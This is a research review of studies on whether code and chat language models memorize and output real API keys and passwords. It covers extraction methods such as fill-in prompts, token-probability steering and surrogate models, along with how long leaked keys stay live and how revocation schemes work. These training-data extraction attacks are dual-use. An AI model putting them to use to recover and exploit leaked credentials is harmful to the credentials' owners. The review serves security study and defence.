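Huang and colleagues tested whether tools that programmers already used would output real credentials. They could not plant secrets in the tools' training data or inspect it, so they used GitHub as a stand-in. They took 900 public code files, 50 for each of 18 types of credential, removed the credential from each file and had the tools fill the gap. They discarded malformed and obviously fake answers and searched GitHub for the rest. An invented random string would almost never match anything there, so they treated a match as evidence of memorization.

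GitHub Copilot produced 2,702 well-formed credentials, and Amazon's CodeWhisperer produced 129. Much of the difference is because Copilot offered up to ten suggestions at a time and CodeWhisperer only one. The researchers found 200 of Copilot's credentials and 18 of CodeWhisperer's on GitHub. These counts are minimums because GitHub's search does not cover older versions of a project.

In 103 of Copilot's 200 matches, the credential was the one the researchers had removed from that file. Copilot therefore restored at most about 11% of the 900 missing credentials, and CodeWhisperer about 1%. The other matches were credentials from elsewhere on GitHub.

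These tests helped the tools a lot, because each prompt was a public file that the tool may well have seen in training. In a smaller comparison, the researchers wrote 90 prompts themselves. Copilot produced 8 matching credentials, or about 9 per 100 prompts, compared with 22 per 100 when it had the public files. Code Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, produced one, and the other four tools produced none. This second test is closer to the situation of an agent writing code for a new task.

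The matches also include strings of little value. Some of the 18 types are identifiers that give no access without a second, secret part. The two keys that the researchers confirmed as working, both samples from Stripe's documentation, were among the easiest to obtain. Five of the six tools produced one, and four produced the other. This is consistent with models mainly memorizing widely copied strings. A key that several tools produce may be a common example.

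The study is also old for this field. Huang and colleagues tested Copilot in the summer of 2023, when it ran on a 12-billion-parameter model.

### Open-weight models

*Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* examines models with public weights, which let the researchers see the probability of every token. They first compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones, all produced by the same model. The first few tokens of a real key had fairly low probabilities, but later probabilities rose quickly and stayed high, passing 0.9 by the tenth token in Google keys. Token probabilities in the invented keys remained scattered.

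The researchers attribute this to early uncertainty that disappears once the output matches a memorized string. That fits what is known about context, since a standard line of code does little to single out one key, but the key's first characters may be enough to identify the rest.

The researchers then used these differences to steer five models, with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, towards memorized keys. Their 1,200 prompts covered six common types of credential. The models produced 2,684 well-formed keys, and the researchers confirmed 1,076 (40%) of them. The smallest model produced 95 of the confirmed keys, and a version of Code Llama produced 358. Steering helped, but a standard search for each model's most probable output found 845 without it.

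The figure of 1,076 is the sum of five models' results, so a key that several models produced counts several times. It also combines keys that a service still accepted with keys that the researchers merely found on GitHub, so it does not show how many worked.

Stripe test keys were the largest group of confirmed keys. Developers use them to try out payments without moving money, and the two sample keys in Stripe's documentation are of this type. The researchers excluded obvious examples when they searched GitHub, but they counted any key that a service accepted, so they may have counted these samples as real, possibly many times.

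The models did much worse on eight other types of credential. They produced 1,139 well-formed keys, of which the researchers could confirm only 81, or 7%. The steered models produced 101 well-formed GitHub personal access tokens, none of which the researchers could confirm. Some may have been real tokens that their owners later revoked and deleted from GitHub. Amazon access keys are among the most common credentials on GitHub, but the models produced only 11 that the researchers could confirm. The researchers think the models had mostly memorized the sample keys that people copy from documentation.

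### Which secrets models learn most easily

Most keys are harder for models to learn than some other sensitive details in code. Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, compared keys with passwords, usernames, names, email addresses and IP addresses. They collected 9,000 Java files, 1,500 for each type, and used most of them to further train, or fine-tune, six existing code models.

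The models went through the files ten times. After each pass, the researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to the correct tokens of each secret. They used the average over the ten passes to measure confidence and the standard deviation to measure variability. They called a secret easy to learn if it had high confidence and low variability, and hard to learn if both were low.

IP addresses were comparatively easy, while most keys, passwords and usernames were hard. The models later reproduced keys and passwords less often than IP addresses. Entropy explains much of this difference. An IPv4 address has at most 32 bits of entropy, and a long random key can have five or six times as much.

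The models nonetheless predicted a few keys easily, with confidence close to 0.9. Yang and colleagues took their files from version 2 of The Stack, which developers commonly use to train code models, so the models may already have memorized some of these keys. Others may not have been keys, since two experts who checked a sample were confident that only about nine in ten of the strings were sensitive.

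Yang and colleagues conclude that how easily a model learns a secret causally affects how likely it is to leak it. Their analysis adjusts for features of the surrounding code, such as its length and complexity, but not for the number of copies of each secret in the models' original training data. More copies would make a secret both easier to learn and more likely to leak, so the causal claim is less convincing than the reported difference between types of secret.

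Leading commercial models are far larger than any of these, and size probably affects how much a model leaks. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares Pythia models that differ only in size by counting the real email addresses each one produced from its training data. A model with 160 million parameters produced 6, and one with 1.4 billion, about nine times as many, produced 263. Leaks of keys from commercial models may not increase with size in the same way, because an email address often contains a name or a familiar domain, which leaves less to memorize, and because commercial developers may clean their data more thoroughly.

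### Commercial chat models

In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five larger models, three from OpenAI and two from DeepSeek, programming tasks that involved 15 kinds of personal or secret information, including secret keys. They used an automated check to remove implausible answers, then searched GitHub for the rest. They set aside strings that appeared there very often and inspected the remaining matches by hand. This test is stricter than a GitHub match alone because it should exclude most widely copied samples.

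On average, each OpenAI model produced 181 plausible secret keys, and the researchers confirmed that 8 of them, or about 4%, were real. Each DeepSeek model produced about 302, of which they confirmed 6, or 2%. Email addresses were real more often, 10% of the time for the OpenAI models and 20% for the DeepSeek models. This agrees with the finding that random strings are harder to learn.

Even these small numbers may include false positives. Ge and colleagues gave the models realistic examples to imitate, including some from leaks they had confirmed in earlier runs, so a model could have copied all or part of a matching string from its prompt. However, the researchers could not confirm keys that their owners had deleted from GitHub, so they regard their totals as minimums.

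GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the DeepSeek models in this study are no longer among the most advanced. Zhao and colleagues make the strongest claim about more recent models.

### A controlled test with fine-tuned keys

Earlier work on open-weight models relied on token probabilities, which commercial services usually do not provide. Zhao and colleagues asked whether someone who sees only a model's text can extract keys more effectively than by querying it directly. They collected a target model's answers, trained their own model on them, and used it to generate and sort more candidate keys.

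They tried this first on keys that they had put into the models themselves. They fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on code containing 500 keys, 100 from each of five services. Plain querying, which takes a model's single most probable answer, recovered on average 28 of every 100 keys from DeepSeek-Coder, 30 from Qwen2.5-Coder and 44 from Llama 3. The new method's best results were 35, 35 and 49.

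The improvement was therefore about five to seven keys per hundred. Zhao and colleagues report a gain over earlier methods of up to 57.1% in the paper's introduction, but up to 25.0% in its conclusion. The 25.0% figure matches the rise from 28 to 35 keys, while the 57.1% figure does not appear in the table of recovered keys. They also report that their method generates keys up to 34.8 times faster than an earlier one, but this comparison excludes the time needed to query the target and train the second model.

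The improvement is likely to be modest, because a second model trained on the first one's answers cannot learn a random key unless those answers reveal at least part of it, even if the first model has memorized it. The second model can combine partly correct answers, and Zhao and colleagues say that different answers may contain complementary fragments of a key. Some of the gain may come from trying more answers, since plain querying stops at the most probable one.

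Results varied so widely between services that an average across them is a poor guide to any particular kind of key. Plain querying recovered 51 to 59 of the 100 Google keys but only 4 to 14 of the OpenAI keys. Differences in key length and format may explain part of this variation, but they cannot explain the results for Stripe test keys, where plain querying recovered 3 from one model and 56 from another that had trained on the same 100.

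The source of the keys is also slightly unclear. Zhao and colleagues first say they collected 500 valid keys from the services, but later say they generated all the keys themselves and kept them private. Both could be true if they created the keys in their own accounts. That would be the better design, because none of the models could have seen the keys in pretraining.

### Why fine-tuning is not pretraining

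The main weakness of this test as a guide to real models is that the models saw the keys during fine-tuning. The 100 keys for a service made up a tiny, concentrated dataset and were among the last things the models learned. In pretraining, a leaked key is a far smaller part of the data, and the model usually goes through much more training afterwards.

In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of StarCoder2, an open code model, on 20,000 Java files that they had checked against its original training data to avoid overlap. After three passes over these files, the models could complete 5% to 8% of the passages that appeared once, up from about 2% before fine-tuning, and 45% to 54% of those that appeared three times.

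In Zhao and colleagues' test, plain querying recovered 28% to 44% of the keys. The two studies' results are not directly comparable because Salerno and colleagues tested 50-token passages of ordinary code, which are longer than many keys but much more predictable. Still, the comparison suggests that Zhao and colleagues' set-up made memorization unusually likely. The small dataset is a likely reason, and the number of passes may be another.

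Salerno and colleagues also found that fine-tuning makes text memorized in pretraining harder to extract. Before fine-tuning, the largest model completed 45.5% of a set of passages that appeared several times in its pretraining data. Afterwards, it completed 15.5%, with most of the drop coming in the first pass. Commercial developers also train their models further after pretraining, partly to make them decline harmful requests, and this may make keys from the pretraining data harder to extract too. But the keys may still be in the weights.

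In the controlled test, the researchers knew exactly which keys the models were trained on, so they could tell real keys from invented ones without searching GitHub. The test shows that models of this size can memorize random keys and reproduce some of them in full, but it cannot show how many keys a model would retain from pretraining.

### Six keys from deployed models

Zhao and colleagues then applied the method to three models they had not trained. They show six keys, with the middle characters masked. Alibaba's Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, a model the paper calls GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two. The researchers matched all six to keys on GitHub but did not test whether any was live.

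This is the best evidence so far that recent commercial models can output real keys, since random guessing could not have produced six complete matches. But the paper presents the keys as "representative" and does not report how many queries the researchers made, how many other keys they obtained or how many invented ones came with them. The result therefore shows that such leaks are possible, but not whether they are common enough to be a serious risk.

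The models may also have looked up the keys instead of recalling them. The description of the test does not mention whether they could search the web or read files. The abstract describes the deployed systems as "spanning OpenAI and Claude Code", and Claude Code is an agent that can use such tools. It is quite possible that the researchers tested the models without tools, in which case this concern would not apply.

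A GitHub match is weaker evidence that a key is real in 2026 than it was in 2023. Huang and colleagues could reasonably assume that an invented key would not be on GitHub. Models now write a large share of public code, and some of that code contains invented keys. If a model tends to invent the same string repeatedly, a developer may already have published it, and a later search would find a match for a key that no service ever issued. None of these studies measures how often this happens. It probably accounts for few matches, but there are only six examples, and five are for the same service. The company whose service a key appears to be for could check its own records to see whether it issued the key, without anyone having to use it.

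The test suggests that newer, larger models also memorize keys, although all six keys were already public. Commercial model training has changed in many ways since Huang and colleagues tested Copilot, but models apparently still reproduce real keys from public code.

### How many of the keys are real

About 2% to 40% of the keys that models output are real, depending on the study. The table gives the number of well-formed or plausible keys in each study and the number that the researchers confirmed. The numbers for Ge and colleagues are averages per model.

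| Study | Models | Plausible keys | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | GitHub Copilot | 2,702 | 200 | 7% |
| Huang and colleagues | CodeWhisperer | 129 | 18 | 14% |
| Huang and colleagues | Two open-weight models | 152 | 35 | 23% |
| Huang and colleagues | ChatGPT and Gemini | 538 | 12 | 2% |
| *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* | Five open-weight models, six common types | 2,684 | 1,076 | 40% |
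| *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization* | The same models, eight other types | 1,139 | 81 | 7% |
| Ge and colleagues | Three OpenAI models | 181 | 8 | 4% |
| Ge and colleagues | Two DeepSeek models | 302 | 6 | 2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three models fine-tuned on the keys | Not given as one total | Not given as one total | 2% to 24%, by service |
| Zhao and colleagues | Three deployed models | Not reported | 6 shown | Unknown |

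The highest share comes from a study in which the researchers could see and steer the model's token probabilities. Users of commercial services usually cannot do this. The share for the general-purpose chat models in the table is 2% to 4%. Those models may have memorized fewer keys, or they may make up more of them. ChatGPT and Gemini, for instance, are built to answer requests, so when asked for a key they may produce a string in the right format even if they have not memorized one.

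The shares also depend on how each study confirmed that a key was real. Huang and colleagues counted every GitHub match, including documentation samples, while Ge and colleagues tried to exclude samples by hand. Applying the stricter standard to the earlier results would lower their shares. Counting keys that have since disappeared from GitHub would raise every share by an unknown amount, except in Zhao and colleagues' controlled test, because they had a complete list of the keys.

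That controlled test shows how hard the sorting is even in favourable conditions. In one configuration, the method recovered 170 real keys, which made up 6.85% of its plausible candidates:

170 ÷ 0.0685 ≈ 2,480 candidates, of which about 2,310 were invented

The researchers had already applied their full set of checks for implausible keys. With only the basic checks, on length, format and dictionary words, the share was 6.22%. Adding two checks for repetitive strings raised it only to 6.85%, because a good invented key looks just like a real one. The only way to tell them apart is to find the key in public code or try it on the service. At the rates Ge and colleagues report, a person or agent who could not search GitHub would have to try about 23 keys from an OpenAI model, or 50 from a DeepSeek model, to reach one that had ever been in public code.

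## Passwords and breach dumps

Passwords are harder to study than API keys because a model can output a real password without having memorized anyone's secret. It might have learned which passwords are common, including manufacturers' defaults, or learned from lists of stolen passwords that thieves published. Only learning that a particular account has a particular password would be memorization of a person's secret, and there is almost no published evidence on whether general models have memorized any such pairings.

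### Common and default passwords

Manufacturers print default passwords in manuals so that new owners can log in for the first time. A model that outputs one is repeating public documentation. Common passwords are nearly as easy to find because so many people choose the same ones. They are also far easier to guess than a random key, as the entropy calculation showed.

A model that gives the correct password for a real account has not necessarily memorized the pairing. If 1% of a site's users chose the same password, a model that gave that password for every account would be right 1% of the time without having learned anything about any of the users. To show that it had memorized pairings, a model would have to do better than guessing based only on how common each password is.

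### What breach dumps contain

A breach dump is a published collection of account data stolen from a service, often with usernames and passwords. Most services store passwords as hashes, which are scrambled versions that can't be directly reversed. *Generative Deep Learning Techniques for Password Generation* (2020) notes that leaks rarely contain readable passwords, and that people recover the rest by guessing. Lists recovered this way therefore lean towards passwords that someone could already guess. The best-known leak of readable passwords came from RockYou, a maker of social media apps that had stored its users' passwords in that form.

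Many published lists contain only passwords. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, offers one with 14,344,391 entries for research on password guessing. The person who compiled it removed names and email addresses, so a model trained on this list could learn which passwords people choose but could not learn whose they were.

Other collections keep each password paired with its username. *Online Password Guessability via Multi-Dimensional Rank Estimation* (2019) used a compilation of 1.4 billion usernames and passwords from many separate leaks. The username is usually an email address, but the password is for the breached service and may not open the email account.

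### Whether dumps reach training data

Nobody seems to have published an audit of a pretraining corpus that looks for breach dumps. Searches of the web and a large preprint archive found no studies of breach dumps, combined login lists, the RockYou list or dumps from text-sharing sites in training data, although the searches did not cover news reports. *What's In My Big Data?* (2024), which analyses several large corpora, explains that such work is difficult because developers release little of their data and the corpora are so big. Its examples of personal data are email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, not passwords.

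The large scans for live credentials miss passwords with no distinctive format, so they do not fill this gap. Common Crawl could contain a dump of stolen logins for a shopping site, and Leon's total would not include them.

Training data very probably includes lists of common passwords, which are short and easy to find. *Combing for Credentials* (2022), a study of email software that suggests replies, took its test passwords from a public list of the 10,000 most common. It is less clear whether training data includes whole dumps with usernames. Filters that favour well-written pages would probably discard a page of email addresses and passwords, but fragments could survive, especially in code repositories.

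Even if a dump reached a training corpus, most of its pairings would probably appear only a few times, and models are poor at memorizing text that is repeated so rarely. An account that appears in many compilations would be at greater risk.

### How to test for a memorized pairing

The closest published precedent for such a test uses email addresses instead of passwords. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) distinguish memorization from association. In their terms, a model has memorized an address if it can produce the address when given the text that came before it in the training data. It can associate the address with its owner if it can produce the address from a prompt written without seeing the training data, usually one containing the owner's name. An attacker who wants a particular person's details normally needs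 association.

Researchers tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained partly on emails from the energy company Enron. They collected 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from these emails, leaving out Enron's own addresses because they followed an obvious pattern. Given 200 tokens of the original text, the largest model completed 8.8% of the addresses. When the prompts instead gave the owner's name and the address's domain (the part after the @ sign), the model got up to 37% right, but a simple rule based on common address patterns got 47%. When the prompts gave the name but not the domain, the best result was 40 correct addresses, or 1.24%.

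To find out how many of the 40 were guesses, the researchers repeated the test on the same number of addresses that were not in the training data. The model got about 6 of these right (0.19%). The difference of about 34 is evidence that the model had learned something about those particular people from the training data. Researchers could test passwords the same way, by comparing accounts that are in a dump with accounts that are not.

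Comparing how well a model does on accounts leaked before and after its training cutoff can reveal memorization only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) warn in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that text from after the cutoff often differs from older text in other ways. Accounts from a recent breach could differ too, for example because websites now require longer passwords. A model might then do worse on the newer accounts even if it had memorized none of the older ones. Compilations of breach dumps cause another problem, since an account missing from one dump may be in another that the model was trained on.

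People also build passwords from their names and usernames, so a model may work out a password from the prompt. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, found this problem with email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. In models of up to 13 billion parameters, prompts that contained a person's name produced the right email address at most 0.06% of the time. About 80% of the recovered addresses were at Gmail, and most closely followed the owner's name. The models also produced a few Russian phone numbers, but in every case the digits were already in the email address in the prompt. When Luo and colleagues counted only cases where the prompt revealed little about the answer, the success rate fell to nearly zero.

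Planting made-up accounts in the training data avoids most of these difficulties, as planting random numbers did in *The Secret Sharer*. The password can be a common one, as long as it is assigned to the account at random. Zhang and colleagues make clear that the statistics depend on this random assignment, so they do not apply to real accounts, whose owners chose their own passwords.

*Combing for Credentials* planted 100 such pairings, each made of an email address and a common password. The researchers noted that extracting only one half of a login "has limited practicality". A model that had memorized all 100 passwords but none of the pairings would guess the right password by chance for about one account in 100. However, the researchers added the logins during fine-tuning, which makes memorization much more likely than pretraining does.

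Results for email addresses could understate the risk from dumps in one respect. An attacker usually does not know the text that surrounded an address in training, but a line in a dump may contain only a username and a password, so anyone who knows the username has all the context for the password.

### What studies of usernames and passwords found

No published study appears to have tested whether a general model memorized real account-password pairs during pretraining, and searches of the same preprint archive found no such test. Several studies have examined usernames and passwords separately or counted them among other personal details.

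Models can memorize usernames from very little text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reproduced six usernames from a chat that appeared in only one training document.

In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) tested Codex, the model then behind GitHub Copilot. They gave it 512 prompts that asked for personal information, collected five answers to each, and checked the most promising ones against GitHub, where they confirmed 43 leaks. Only 2 were among the 225 answers to prompts for passwords, PINs and tokens, and none were among the 85 answers to prompts for account names.

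In 30 of the 43 leaks, the information was real but belonged to someone other than the subject of the prompt, often a person mentioned nearby in the same file. One would expect this from a model that had memorized personal details but not whose they were. Niu and colleagues classed both password leaks as matching the prompt. But neither of the two password examples they print identifies an account, and one looks like a hash, which could not be used to log in directly. They did not test any of the credentials.

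Ge and colleagues found more in their tests of OpenAI and DeepSeek models. For every thousand requests, they confirmed 15.9 passwords and 34.6 usernames from the OpenAI models, and 7.5 passwords and 9.4 usernames from the DeepSeek models. Of the plausible answers from the OpenAI models, about 4% of secret keys, 10% of passwords and 41% of usernames turned out to be real.

Guessing would produce that order, since usernames are the easiest of the three to guess and keys the hardest. Memorization would too, because predictable strings are easier to memorize. Ge and colleagues did not compare these results with results for usernames and passwords from outside the training data, so their figures cannot distinguish the two explanations.

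The paper's closest measure of how often usernames appeared with their passwords is its count of answers that contained at least two connected pieces of secret information. About one in 3,000 answers did. Some of these may have included a username with its password, but the paper does not break the figure down.

Both studies relied on GitHub to confirm that a password was real, but passwords invented by models are now a known source of false matches there. McDaniel's *The Bot Left a Fingerprint* describes how GitGuardian collected 200 passwords from each of 40 models and found that many models produced the same password more than once. Only 35% of the passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique. GitGuardian then examined 34 million passwords it had seen on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026, and judged that models had generated 28,000 of them.

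That is fewer than one in a thousand, and GitGuardian's method was meant to be conservative. The chance of a false match could still be much higher for a model that often repeats itself. This risk matters less for CodexLeaks, which predates most model-written code, than for tests of current models.

Experiments with planted passwords show that models can memorize them under favourable training conditions. *PrivCode* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter code model that leaked every type of planted information, including passwords and usernames, after fine-tuning on 10 copies. Each planted example contained only one type, so the experiment did not test whether the model could link a password to its username. In *Leaking LoRa* (2025), researchers deliberately overtrained a model on data that included 200 passwords from the RockYou leak and recovered 37. They did not attach the passwords to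 named accounts either. Simpler passwords were generally easier to recover, so a few of the 37 may have been guesses.

A pretraining experiment by Wei and colleagues gives some idea of how hard pairings are for models to learn. They inserted chats between people with randomly assigned usernames into the training data. Given a description of a person whose chat had appeared 64 times, the best model picked the right username from ten options 34% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. It did little better than chance when given the username and asked for the description.

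Wei and colleagues also trained a model on many rewordings of each biography. At high numbers of repetitions, this model was better than one trained on exact copies at recovering details from the name alone. Breach dumps tend to repeat a pairing in the same bare form, which may make it harder for a model to produce the password in other contexts.

### Models built to guess passwords

Some researchers deliberately train models on leaked passwords to study how easily people's passwords can be guessed. PassGPT (2023) was trained only on such leaks. According to *PassGPT+* (2026), PassGPT guessed about 20% more unseen passwords than PassGAN, an earlier model. PagPassGPT (2024) uses common password patterns to guide its guesses and had a higher hit rate than PassGPT. PassGPT+ starts from a model already trained on ordinary language and also outperforms PassGPT.

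These results do not show whether general models have memorized leaked passwords. The researchers supplied the leaks themselves, so the models' success is not evidence of what an ordinary pretraining corpus contains. They also measured success on passwords the models had not seen, which tests how well a model has learned people's password habits. The PassGPT+ results do suggest that general language training helps a model learn those habits, since people often make passwords out of words and names.

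Most such models train on passwords without usernames, so they cannot learn which username goes with which password. *Your Email Address Holds the Key* (2023) describes an exception, a model trained on 1.4 billion leaked pairs of email addresses and passwords to study how the two are related. But the researchers again chose the data, and a developer of a general model would have little reason to include it.

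*When Intelligence Fails* (2025) tested three small, open, general-purpose models with no special training. Each model received 20,000 profiles of invented people and had ten guesses at each person's password. The models were right less than 1.5% of the time. They could not have memorized the passwords of people who did not exist, so the test measured only guessing. Current models are far larger and would probably guess better, but a higher score on invented people would not be evidence of memorization.

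## Whether a recalled credential would be of use

A credential that a model recalls is useful to an intruder only if it is real, still works and gives access to something valuable. Many leaked credentials keep working for years, so even old training data can contain usable ones. It is much less certain that current models would recall such a credential during an ordinary task.

### Six conditions

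Take one credential that somebody has leaked. An agent can get in by recalling it only if all of these are true:

- C: the credential was in the text that the developer collected.
- F: it survived filtering.
- R: the model recalls it in full while working on a relevant task.
- S: the agent picks it out from any invented credentials.
- L: the service still accepts it.
- V: it opens something the intruder wants.

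The probability of access is then:

P(access) = P(C) × P(F | C) × P(R | C, F) × P(S | C, F, R) × P(L | C, F, R, S) × P(V | C, F, R, S, L)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each term covers only the cases that have met all the earlier conditions. These conditions matter because the keys that models recall best are widely copied, and many of them are documentation samples. The share of all leaked keys that still work may therefore be a poor estimate of the share of recalled keys that still work.

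The table gives the closest published figure for each term.

| Condition | Closest published figure | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus (C) | None for a given leaked key | What commercial developers collect |
| Survives filtering (F) | About 35%, from Rabin and colleagues' comparison of two releases of one public corpus | How well commercial filters work |
| Recalled (R) | At most 11%, when Huang and colleagues gave Copilot the file the key came from | The rate for current models on ordinary tasks |
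| Picked out (S) | 2% to 40% of the keys that models output are real | How well an agent could sort them |
| Still live (L) | 18% to 42% of well-formed keys on websites, for four services that Demir and colleagues checked | The share of recalled keys that work |
| Worth having (V) | 27% of live Amazon cloud keys could list stored data, in Ayrey's scan | What a recalled key would open |

These figures come from different sets of keys, so multiplying them together would not give a meaningful estimate, but they do show where the uncertainty is greatest. Published estimates for L run from about a fifth to nearly nine-tenths, depending on the service and on which keys the researchers started with. That range would change the answer about fivefold. R could be several percent or thousands of times smaller, and no study has measured it for a leading model working on another task. Commercial filtering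 is almost as uncertain, because a developer that removes every key a scanner recognizes would bring F close to zero for those types of key.

There is also almost no evidence on whether recalled keys work. Huang and colleagues found two that worked, both harmless samples. Zhao and colleagues did not test the keys in their study.

### How long leaked credentials stay live

A leaked key that isn't revoked within days usually keeps working for a long time. In *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, Leon tracked 10,000 secrets from public GitHub repositories. After 31 days, 74% still worked, and most of the revocations had come in the first three days. The title overstates this result, since a month of tracking cannot show that a key will never be revoked.

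GitGuardian has followed leaked credentials for longer. It retested credentials that had worked when it first found them, and reports that 77% of those from 2025 were still valid, as were 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and, after four years, 64% from 2022.

Keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS) seem to last even longer. *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Still Active* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found 9,308 leaked keys that still worked. Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* reports that 88% were still active and that the median leaked key had been active for five years. It gives a total of 64,024 leaked keys, but 9,308 is 88% of only about 10,600, so the percentage probably applies to a smaller group that Truffle Security could test, perhaps those for which it had both parts of the key.

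Demir and colleagues found much lower shares of working keys on websites. There, 19% of well-formed AWS keys still worked, as did 18% of OpenAI keys, 40% of keys for the email service SendGrid and 42% of Stripe keys. The difference is probably mainly because GitGuardian began with keys that it knew had worked, while Demir and colleagues began with every string in the right format, including keys that owners had revoked long before. A model is trained on dead keys as well as live ones, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to whether a recalled key would work.

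Leaked keys can keep working for years. Truffle Security reports that half of the 543,699 live credentials in its scan of The Stack had been public for at least 784 days, and a tenth for more than 6.3 years. The oldest was an AWS key in a file last changed in November 2009. These figures cover only keys that still worked, so they do not show how long a typical leaked key lasts.

### From data cutoff to use

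A model's training data usually ends some months before its release, and people may keep using the model for a year or more. Truffle Security tested the credentials it found in The Stack after a similar interval, almost a year after the crawl ended. But nobody had tested them when the crawl ended, so the share that stayed valid over that time is unknown.

GitGuardian's 2022 group does provide a share. GitGuardian found that nearly 70% of the group were valid in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026:

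64 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.91

About nine in ten of the keys that worked at the start of the year still worked at the end. For keys that were already a few years old at the cutoff, a year's delay would reduce the number that still work by only about a tenth. Keys leaked in the last few days before the cutoff would stop working faster, because owners are most likely to revoke a key soon after it leaks.

### What live credentials open

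Whether a live key is useful depends on what the intruder wants. Many different keys could serve an intruder who wants free use of any paid service, but someone trying to enter a particular company needs one of that company's keys, and few models are likely to have memorized one.

A small number of keys also account for much of the potential damage. Demir and colleagues found 119 live GitHub tokens on websites that together gave access to 9,720 repositories. One token gave access to 3,496, and some gave access to none. Others gave control of whole organizations.

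GitGuardian and Ayrey describe the value of leaked database credentials differently. GitGuardian says that the long-lived credentials it studied, including those for databases, gave access to production systems and were not test credentials. Ayrey found 8,594 working database logins in public training datasets, but many of the names suggested tutorials and side projects. The median MongoDB database held just 2.8 megabytes, though a few were much larger, including one of 617.7 gigabytes. Ayrey's description is more convincing because it includes the sizes of the databases, and more relevant to what a model might recall because it covers credentials found in training data.

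### Revocation and automatic alerts

Revoking a key makes every copy useless at once, including any in a model's weights. Owners often hesitate to do so because, as GitGuardian explains, the same key may be in several repositories, build systems and suppliers' systems, and replacing it could break any of them. Their fear is reasonable given the 14-hour outage at Microsoft's cloud service in 2021, which followed an error in replacing secrets, according to *What are the Practices for Secret Management in Software Artifacts?* (2022).

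Code-hosting sites can alert the service that issued a key without waiting for the key's owner. According to GitHub's *Secret scanning partner program*, a participating service gives GitHub a pattern that matches its keys. GitHub searches public repositories and public npm packages for the pattern and sends the service each match, with its type and usually its location. The service checks whether the key is real and, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning for partners*, decides whether to revoke it, issue a new one or contact the owner.

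GitHub advises its partners to treat every reported key as compromised but does not require them to revoke it. Their responses vary:

- GitHub revokes its own personal access tokens when they leak publicly and emails the owner, as GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024) explains.
- Highnote, a payments company, also revokes its tokens and helps customers replace them, according to GitHub (2023).
- Hugging Face immediately revokes its own tokens when they appear in a public repository, but only for organizations on its Enterprise plan. Ayrey says that other users get an email.
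- AWS attaches a policy that restricts what a leaked key can do, then notifies the owner at once. It leaves the key working so as not to interrupt the customer's systems.
- Cloudsmith, which hosts software packages, notifies the customer, as Cloudsmith's *Supply Chain Security* describes.

The AWS approach is a compromise between security and keeping customers' systems running. Help Net Security reports that 929 of the keys in Truffle Security's study were already under AWS's restrictive policy. The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* says the policy still permits seriously harmful actions.

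Automatic revocation can be almost instant, but there is little evidence on how quickly services act overall. GitHub's instructions to partners set no deadline. Revocations in Leon's study were concentrated in its first three days, which is consistent with prompt alerts, though some of those owners may have noticed the leak themselves.

### What the alerts miss

Like secret scanners, these schemes work best for keys with a distinctive format and a single issuer, so they miss most passwords. They have similar problems with database connection strings and private encryption keys, which GitHub treats as generic patterns and does not block by default. Truffle Security calculates that 51.8% of the live credentials in The Stack were of types that GitHub's default blocking would let through. That figure covers only blocking, not alerts to the issuer. Google API keys, for instance, are on GitHub's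 list of patterns, but GitHub does not block them because some are meant to appear on public web pages.

Mascellino (2026), in *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate*, reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys for GitHub Apps, programs that act on GitHub for their users. All of them still worked, and some gave administrator access. Ayrey notes that standard scanners label such a key only as a generic private key. Identifying what the key opens requires a second piece of information, which may be in another file. Similarly, when a credential has two parts, GitHub alerts the issuer only if both are in the same file.

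New services are often unprotected at first. GitGuardian cites the 113,000 newly leaked DeepSeek keys it found in 2025 as an example. Five of the six keys that Zhao and colleagues obtained from deployed models were also for DeepSeek. Coverage is still growing, and GitHub's *Secret scanning coverage updates* (2026) announced another partner, the app-building company Lovable Labs, in August.

Whether the schemes work also depends on where the leak occurs. GitHub scans its own site and npm but not the rest of the web, which may be why Demir and colleagues found live GitHub tokens on websites. GitLab has a similar scheme, but only for public projects on its most expensive plan, according to its *Automatic response to leaked secrets*.

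Short-lived credentials need no alert because they expire whether or not anyone notices the leak. A credential that lasts an hour would be useless long before a model could learn it.

### Owners who cannot be reached one by one

After the Common Crawl scan turned up thousands of live keys, Leon would have had to contact roughly 12,000 website owners, most of whom probably did not understand how their own sites worked. Emails to all of them might also have looked like spam. Truffle Security instead contacted the services whose customers had exposed the most keys, and together they revoked or replaced several thousand.

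The company used the same approach for the 221,303 credentials in Hugging Face datasets. Ayrey says it warned the people affected by the most serious leaks before publishing and is asking services to revoke the remaining credentials in bulk. Ayrey writes that this is possible only if a service has a way to accept and act on such reports.

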